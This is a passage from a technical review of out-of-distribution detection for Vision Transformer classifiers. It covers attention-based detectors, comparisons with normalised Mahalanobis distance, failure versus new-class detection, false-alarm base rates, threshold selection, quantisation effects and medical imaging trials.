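The profiles have a recognisable structure. Those of the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky have a cosine similarity of 0.94, while those of the Shih-Tzu and the passenger car have a similarity of 0.03. This structure could one day help a person understand why the detector rejected an image, but not until someone works out what the individual units represent.

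### Attention as a mask and as a score

*Attention Masking for Improved Near Out-of-Distribution Image Detection* (2023) describes a detector that hides the less-attended parts of an image before it computes the Mahalanobis distance, so an unexpected object in the background can no longer shift the features. The accompanying code, *OOD with ViT* (Sim, Lee and Choi, 2023), includes attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers into one map. The detector presumably uses this map to select which patches to hide.

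With a ViT-Base model pretrained at large scale, masking raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 92.9%. Fort and colleagues had already reached 95.5% on this test with a ViT-B/16 and an unmasked Mahalanobis distance, so better fine-tuning helped more than the mask. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR, masking gave a larger average gain of 7%. This is plausible because a network that has not learned which objects matter should benefit more from a mask. The masking study predates Mahalanobis++, and it is unclear whether masking would still help after normalisation.

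In *Leveraging Visual Attention for out-of-distribution Detection*, Cultrera, Seidenari and Del Bimbo (2023) detect OOD images from attention alone. They fine-tune a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and extract a heatmap of the class token's attention to the 14 by 14 patches. They don't specify the layer in their description of the method. They enlarge the heatmaps to 128 by 128 pixels and train a convolutional autoencoder to compress those of ID images to 512 numbers and reconstruct them. The score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that the autoencoder will reconstruct unfamiliar heatmaps badly. The method needs no outliers and no annotation beyond the classifier's labels.

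Cultrera and colleagues test their method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, against each other and against SVHN. They also collected WildCapture, a set of more than 60,000 camera-trap pictures of 15 wildlife species, which they split into known and unknown species. They report that their method does better on WildCapture than conventional approaches.

A heatmap is a narrow basis for this decision because it records where the class token attended but not what the patches contained. The same limitation weakened the attention maps in the OODformer study. A wolf and a dog in the same pose could produce nearly the same heatmap, and a camera trap often photographs different species in front of the same background. Enlarging the map from 196 values to 16,384 pixels adds no information. An autoencoder can also reconstruct an unfamiliar pattern very well if the pattern is simple. A natural check would be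 whether adding the reconstruction error to a Mahalanobis score on the same ViT improves on the Mahalanobis score alone.

### The comparison with normalised Mahalanobis distance

Most of these detectors have never faced Mahalanobis++. The table lists the main setting of each study.

| Detector | Network | ID data | Strongest baseline | Mahalanobis++ tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER on a ViT | ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-10 | energy, same ViT without CIDER | no |
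| PViT | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k | MSP | no |
| PViT | ViT, SWAG weights | ImageNet-1k | ViM | no |
| Selected layers | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k class names | SeTAR with GL-MCM | no |
| Sparse autoencoder | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | yes |
| Attention masking | ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | plain Mahalanobis | no |
| Attention autoencoder | ViT, ImageNet-21k | CIFAR, WildCapture | deterministic baseline | no |

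This is partly because only the work on selected layers and sparse autoencoders appeared after Mahalanobis++. None of the results comes from DeiT or DeiT III, where a better way of reading the features would be most useful.

Oh and colleagues' comparison is in an appendix and uses their own implementation of the normalised scores. The table lists their FPR95 values alongside Bitterwolf and colleagues' measurements of the share of images in each set that show a known object.

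| OOD set | Images with a known object | Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis++ | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 82.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 30.4 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 26.0 | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 17.8 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| NINCO | none, by design | 48.1 | 44.9 | 43.9 |
| **Mean** | | **41.0** | **39.5** | **40.3** |

Both normalised distances average better than the sparse autoencoder, even though the autoencoder adds about 12 million weights and a Mahalanobis detector stores only 1.4 million numbers. The autoencoder beats Mahalanobis++ on only two sets, SSB-hard and Textures, by less than two points each. These sets contain the most known objects, so a detector can lower its FPR95 on them by rejecting images it should accept. On the three cleaner sets, Mahalanobis++ leads by an average of 3.3 points.

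## Does a detector show when the model is outside its competence?

A detector only partly shows when the model is outside its competence. Most of the results so far measure how well a score separates known classes from new ones. A system that should abstain outside its competence instead needs a sign that the classifier is about to be wrong. New classes are only one source of wrong answers, and often not the largest.

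A classifier always mislabels an image from an unknown class, even if the image looks familiar. It can also mislabel a familiar-looking image from a known class, or correctly label an unfamiliar-looking one. The table gives some possible cases for an ImageNet-1k classifier.

| Image and predicted label | Unfamiliar? | Unknown class? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch of a zebra, "zebra" | yes | no | no |
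| Ordinary photograph of a Siberian husky, "Eskimo dog" | no | no | yes |
| Photograph of a donut, "bagel" | hardly | yes | yes |
| Black frame from a broken camera, "velvet" | yes | yes | yes |

A detector that responds only to unfamiliar images would flag the zebra, which the model gets right, and accept the husky, which the model gets wrong.

### Errors that a perfect detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should aim at wrong answers directly. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs on which it agrees with the true label Ω:

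$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Everything else is "out of model scope". The scope depends on the classifier, so two networks trained on the same images have different scopes. Whether an image is OOD depends only on the task and the training data.

Their example of covariate shift shows how hard it is to say where "unfamiliar" begins. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, which lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one at a factor of 2, but at a factor of 4 most of the answers it discarded would be wrong.

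They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which test images were outliers to reject every outlier and accept every ID image. In at least half of their 18 tests with new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on ID images. The networks were DenseNets and ResNets trained on small images.

The 7% depends heavily on how many outliers a test contains. If a share π of the images are outliers and the classifier has accuracy *a* on the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

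$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

When a model with 92% accuracy receives as many outliers as ID images, outliers account for 93% of its errors, in line with the experiment. The Augreg ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 84.5% on ImageNet-1k. If 1% of its inputs were outliers, a perfect OOD detector would catch only 6% of its errors, because the other 94% would be mistakes about known classes.

### Some scores track mistakes and others do not

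In practice, some detectors flag misclassified ID images as well as outliers. Krumpl and colleagues also measured, for their 56 ResNet-50 models, how well each score separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. The table gives these AUROCs next to those for the comparisons with outliers. GRAM is a score based on higher-order statistics of the activations in shallow and deep layers.

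| Score | Correct ID vs misclassified ID | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM detects OOD inputs well, but its score gives no information about mistakes on known classes. The husky misclassified as an Eskimo dog gets a score similar to that of a correctly classified husky. MSP often confuses such mistakes with outliers. However, a system that only needs to separate right answers from wrong ones can ignore the last column, and MSP has the highest value in the other two.

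Yang and colleagues found the same conflict with ImageNet-OOD. They evaluated each score on *new-class detection*, which means separating known classes from new ones, and on *failure detection*, which means separating correctly classified images from everything else. The table shows AUROCs averaged over their 13 convolutional networks, first with ordinary ImageNet images as the known classes and then with sketches of the same classes. The new classes always come from ImageNet-OOD.

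| Score | Photographs, new class | Photographs, failure | Sketches, new class | Sketches, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 | 46.4 | 76.8 |
| MaxLogit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 41.0 | 72.6 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 70.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 64.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 51.0 |

MSP was the best of the nine scores at failure detection on every dataset. With photographs, MaxLogit beat MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but was 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues traced this to the misclassified ImageNet images, which MaxLogit ranked as more familiar than MSP did, while both scores ranked the new classes almost identically. Ranking these images as more familiar improves new-class detection, because they belong to known classes, but it makes errors harder to catch.

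The sketches show how strongly style affects the scores. An AUROC below 50% means the score usually ranks a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one. With the Mahalanobis distance, this happened in 69% of pairs. The score's response to style did not help find classification errors, which could have justified this ranking. It separated correctly classified sketches from misclassified ones only at chance level (51.0%).

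Sketches might simply be farther from the training data than new objects are. To check this, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of known classes. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the images' distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k image, measured in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, a ResNet-50 with energy, ViM or ReAct still detected the renditions more easily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

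Part of this sensitivity does not depend on training. Yang and colleagues computed OOD scores from five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, so the scores could not reflect similarity to training images. The scores still tended to mark blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while detection of ImageNet-OOD images stayed close to chance. Blur and noise evidently change the size of the activations even in an untrained network.

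None of these networks was a Transformer. The Mahalanobis distance in particular does much better on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k than on these networks, so its low values in the table should not be assumed to hold for such a ViT. It is not known whether MSP would still be the best score for catching errors on that ViT.

### Is the whole approach mistaken?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for finding unknown ones. Training a network to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If the dog shares the features that the network uses to identify trucks, the network will confidently classify it as a truck. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, and feature distances measure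 how unusual the features are, but neither measures the probability that the image comes from outside the training distribution.

Li and colleagues' experiments include ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. Many ImageNet images show objects of several known classes, such as a desk with a computer and a cup on it, and human annotators have recorded which classes appear. A classifier should have low confidence in any single label for these images, even though they are in-distribution. The logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, which is good evidence that these scores measure ambiguity. The evidence for the opposite error, confident predictions on outliers, is weaker. The scores were close to chance on the "striped" images from Textures, but many of those images show zebras, which a classifier should label confidently.

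Li and colleagues also estimated how much information the features contain for separating ID from OOD inputs. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out ones, which gives the classifier information that no real detector has. Even with features from ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below a perfect score. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better and a detector could also use other layers.

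For the two ViTs, most of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and this ideal came from features that were irrelevant to the particular outliers. Keeping only the best 32 to 256 principal components raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average across the ViTs and ResNets. However, the components that were best for ImageNet-OOD made a ViT-S/16 worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist, so selecting the useful features requires knowing the outliers.

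The car-and-truck argument shows that good OOD detection is never guaranteed, but how much this matters depends on the breadth of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its Mahalanobis AUROC for dogs was 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k reaches 95.0% on NINCO. A network trained to separate thousands of classes learns many distinctions that also apply to new ones. "Wrong question" is a fair criticism of treating the score as a probability of being OOD, but it doesn't show that the score is useless.

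### Reasons to keep a separate check

There are good reasons to keep a separate check for outliers, although Guérin and colleagues recommend dropping the idea of OOD detection and evaluating every monitor on errors alone. Their approach is an option if wrong answers are what matters.

The appropriate response depends on the cause. If a husky gets the wrong breed label, the operator needs a second opinion or better training data. If the image shows a new species, the model needs a new class, and Yang and colleagues note that detecting new classes remains useful for systems that learn continually. If the frame is black, the operator needs a technician. A single error score would flag all three cases, but the operator could not use it to choose between these responses.

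Reliability estimates from ID images also don't apply to images from new classes. A team can measure that answers with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten on ID images, but this testing would not reveal that answers with the same confidence are always wrong on the new classes.

A system may also have to refuse inputs that it might well classify correctly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* alternatively defines the task as finding inputs to which the model cannot or should not generalise. For example, a hospital may not want a classifier to diagnose children if nobody has tested it on them, even if most of its diagnoses would be correct. Enforcing such a rule requires a check on the input rather than on the expected error.

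Under covariate shift, however, a better classifier is often preferable to a more sensitive detector. Li and colleagues give the example of images from another hospital, which the model should usually classify correctly rather than just flag. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, detection of new classes mostly improved, but accuracy on shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%.

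A system can run both checks, such as MSP for likely mistakes and a feature distance for new classes, as long as it records which check rejected an image. However, each check adds its own false alarms, and there are more of them than expected from benchmark results.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Benchmarks often contain about as many outliers as ID images. In use, outliers may be rare, and Krumpl and colleagues point out that their share is unknown. Suppose that a ViT receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD, and that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images and 20% of the OOD images. This FPR95 of 20% is better than that of the Augreg ViT-B/16 on NINCO. The detector would still reject 495 ID images and only 80 OOD images, so about 86% of the rejected images would be ID.

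| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| ID images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All images | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or 14%. In general, with π for the share of outliers,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The detector's flags would be correct 64% of the time if 10% of the images were OOD, but less than 2% of the time if 0.1% were. FPR95 and AUROC would not change, because neither depends on the proportion of OOD images.

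A better detector would barely help at the same threshold. Even with an FPR95 of zero, the system would flag all 100 outliers and the same 495 ID images, so 17% of its flags would be correct. Changing the threshold would help far more. If the system accepted 99.5% of ID images, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and if it still caught half the outliers, about half of its flags would be correct.

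Whether 14% is too low depends on how the flags are used. A biologist looking for new species would find one in about every seven flagged images, instead of one in a hundred without the detector, and so would have far fewer images to check. A car that braked at every flag would be unusable, because about six in seven flags would be false alarms.

The 495 rejected ID images count as false alarms even though the model would have mislabeled some of them, especially if the score is MSP. If it would have mislabeled 200 of them, 280 of the 575 flags, or about half, would have stopped a wrong answer, even though only 80 of the flagged images were outliers.

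### Choosing a threshold without knowing the outliers

The usual threshold is set to accept 95% of a sample of ID images, since future outliers aren't available for tuning. The sample should be held out from training, because a detector fitted to the training features tends to score training images as more familiar than new images of the same classes. It also has to be large, because with 1,000 images, a threshold meant to reject 5% of ID images may reject anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

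This procedure fixes the number of false alarms as long as the ID images stay the same, but it doesn't determine how many outliers the detector will miss. For the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B/16, the share of outliers missed at the same threshold ranged from 0% for California pitcher plants to 98% for Galápagos fur seals.

Adding some outliers to the tuning set seems an obvious improvement. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this on 24 combinations of dataset, network and score, each against nine kinds of threat: three sets of new classes, three image distortions and three adversarial attacks. They tuned the threshold to catch classification errors and compared four tuning sets:

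- ID images only;
- ID images and examples of the threat in the test;
- ID images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ID images and examples of all nine.

Even a set of only ID images contains examples to reject, because the classifier gets some of those images wrong. Thresholds were best when the actual threat was known. When it was unknown, thresholds chosen with ID images alone were better than or as good as those chosen with ID images and the eight other threats, depending on the measure. Using examples of all nine threats was no better than using the eight others, because the relevant examples made up too small a part of the set.

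Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores too widely, which puts the threshold in the wrong place. Lee and Kang's linear detectors also lost much of their advantage on outliers from new datasets. Generic outliers are therefore a poor substitute for knowing what will go wrong. When a specific problem is expected, such as a fogged lens, examples of it are worth collecting.

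The study also compares the 95% rule with a threshold that maximises the "g-mean", the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted:

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{errors caught} \times \text{correct answers accepted}}$$

Suppose one threshold catches 60% of errors and accepts 95% of correct answers, and a stricter one catches 80% and accepts 85%. Their g-means are 0.75 and 0.82, so the g-mean rule selects the stricter threshold. In the experiments, the g-mean rule balanced catching errors and accepting correct answers better than the 95% rule did, though the 95% rule rejected fewer correct answers.

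However, the g-mean weighs both shares equally, no matter how common errors are or what they cost. On the 10,000 images from above, a ViT with 84.5% accuracy on the 9,900 ID images gives about 8,366 correct answers and 1,634 wrong ones, counting the outliers as wrong. The stricter threshold catches 327 more errors but also rejects 837 more correct answers, so it is worth using only if an undetected error costs at least two and a half times as much as an unnecessary review. A team that can estimate these costs should use them to choose the threshold, and a team that can review only 200 images a day should choose a threshold that fits that limit.

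All these experiments used DenseNets and ResNets on small images. The same procedure can be applied to a ViT, but the tuning sets might rank differently.

### Quantisation and deliberate changes

A team may test a detector at full precision and then compress the model for a small device. Kuang and Wong quantised the weights and activations of small ViT and DeiT III models to 4 bits without retraining. They used MSP as the score and averaged AUPR-out over five OOD datasets.

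| Model | Labelled data | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 4 bits | Loss of AUPR-out, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 81.3 | 64.8 | 15.0 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet-1k | – | – | 9.5 |
| DeiT III-S | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 82.7 | 65.3 | 19.2 |
| DeiT III-S | ImageNet-1k | 81.3 | 66.9 | 12.0 |

Kuang and Wong write these losses as percentages, but the losses match the gaps between the models only if they are percentage points. In both families, the version with the larger pretraining set lost more. For DeiT III, the version trained only on ImageNet-1k was 3.3 points ahead at full precision, and its lead grew to 10.5 points.

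Four bits is an extreme setting, and few people would deploy a classifier that had lost 16 points of accuracy. The four models in the main comparison lost less than 1.5 points of accuracy at 6 bits and almost none at 8 bits.

Checks on ID data can miss damage to the detector. The pretrained ViT-S had the best-calibrated probabilities on ImageNet-1k at every precision, yet it lost 15 points of AUPR-out. The attention maps of the pretrained DeiT III also looked stable at 4 bits, although its detection declined most. The OOD tests therefore need repeating on the compressed model. For a Mahalanobis detector, which Kuang and Wong did not test, the class means and covariance also need recomputing, since quantisation changes the features.

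Detectors also offer little protection against an attacker. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* shows that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a strong ViT detector mistake an outlier for a familiar image, or the reverse. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ensembles of detectors were less affected than the alternatives, but not immune.

### Trials in medicine

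There seem to be no published field trials of detectors built on supervised ViT or DeiT classifiers. The closest evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers have tested related systems on stored patient data.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system built around models that distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. It uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the set contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, here 95%. If the set contains both cancer types, the system abstains. The guarantee holds only if new slides resemble those used for calibration.

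Zhang and colleagues added an equal number of OOD slides to simulate non-cancerous lung tissue reaching the classifier by mistake. The share of slides whose prediction set contained the correct diagnosis fell to 47.7%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, because half the slides had no correct diagnosis among the options and 95% of the other half is 47.5%. With an OOD check that caught 98% of the unsuitable slides, the share rose to 93.1%. The conformal method could not make up for the missing check, which strongly supports keeping OOD detection separate.

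With Inception-v3, a convolutional network, catching 98% of the OOD slides meant also rejecting 13.1% of the suitable ones. If only 1% of slides were OOD, just 7% of the rejected slides would actually be OOD. Two larger models pretrained on pathology images, UNI and CONCH, separated the slides better, with AUROCs of 98.3% and 99.3%, compared with 96.0% for Inception-v3. Which score worked best again depended on the model. A score based on class probabilities was the best choice for Inception-v3, but a score of the same kind had an AUROC of only 85.4% on CONCH.

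Zhang and colleagues also applied the check to slides from a different patient collection, all of which showed one of the two known cancers. The classifier was more often wrong on the slides with the highest OOD scores, so removing them made the remaining diagnoses more accurate. They did not test how pathologists would use the flags or whether patients would benefit, and they call for prospective trials.

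A smaller study, *Differentiating malignancy from liver parenchyma in Ex-Vivo OCT images using anomaly detection*, does use a Vision Transformer. Its detector models normal liver tissue with the features of a small DINOv2 ViT and treats tumours as anomalies. It reached an AUROC of 81.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.8% to 87.5%. The reported sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 80% are probably optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen to maximise accuracy on the test scans. The anomaly here is the tumour being diagnosed, so the results don't show whether such a score can detect when a classifier is outside its competence.

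OOD scores can also be useful when individual flags are unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), from a group that includes researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, combines OOD detection with control charts. These are a tool from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a measured quantity drifts beyond its normal variation. In the example with 10,000 images, a detector that normally flags 5% would be expected to flag 500, with a standard deviation of 22. It flagged 575, which is more than three standard deviations too many. Only one flag in seven was right, but the operator could have seen from the total that something had changed, provided that the normal rate of 5% was accurately known.
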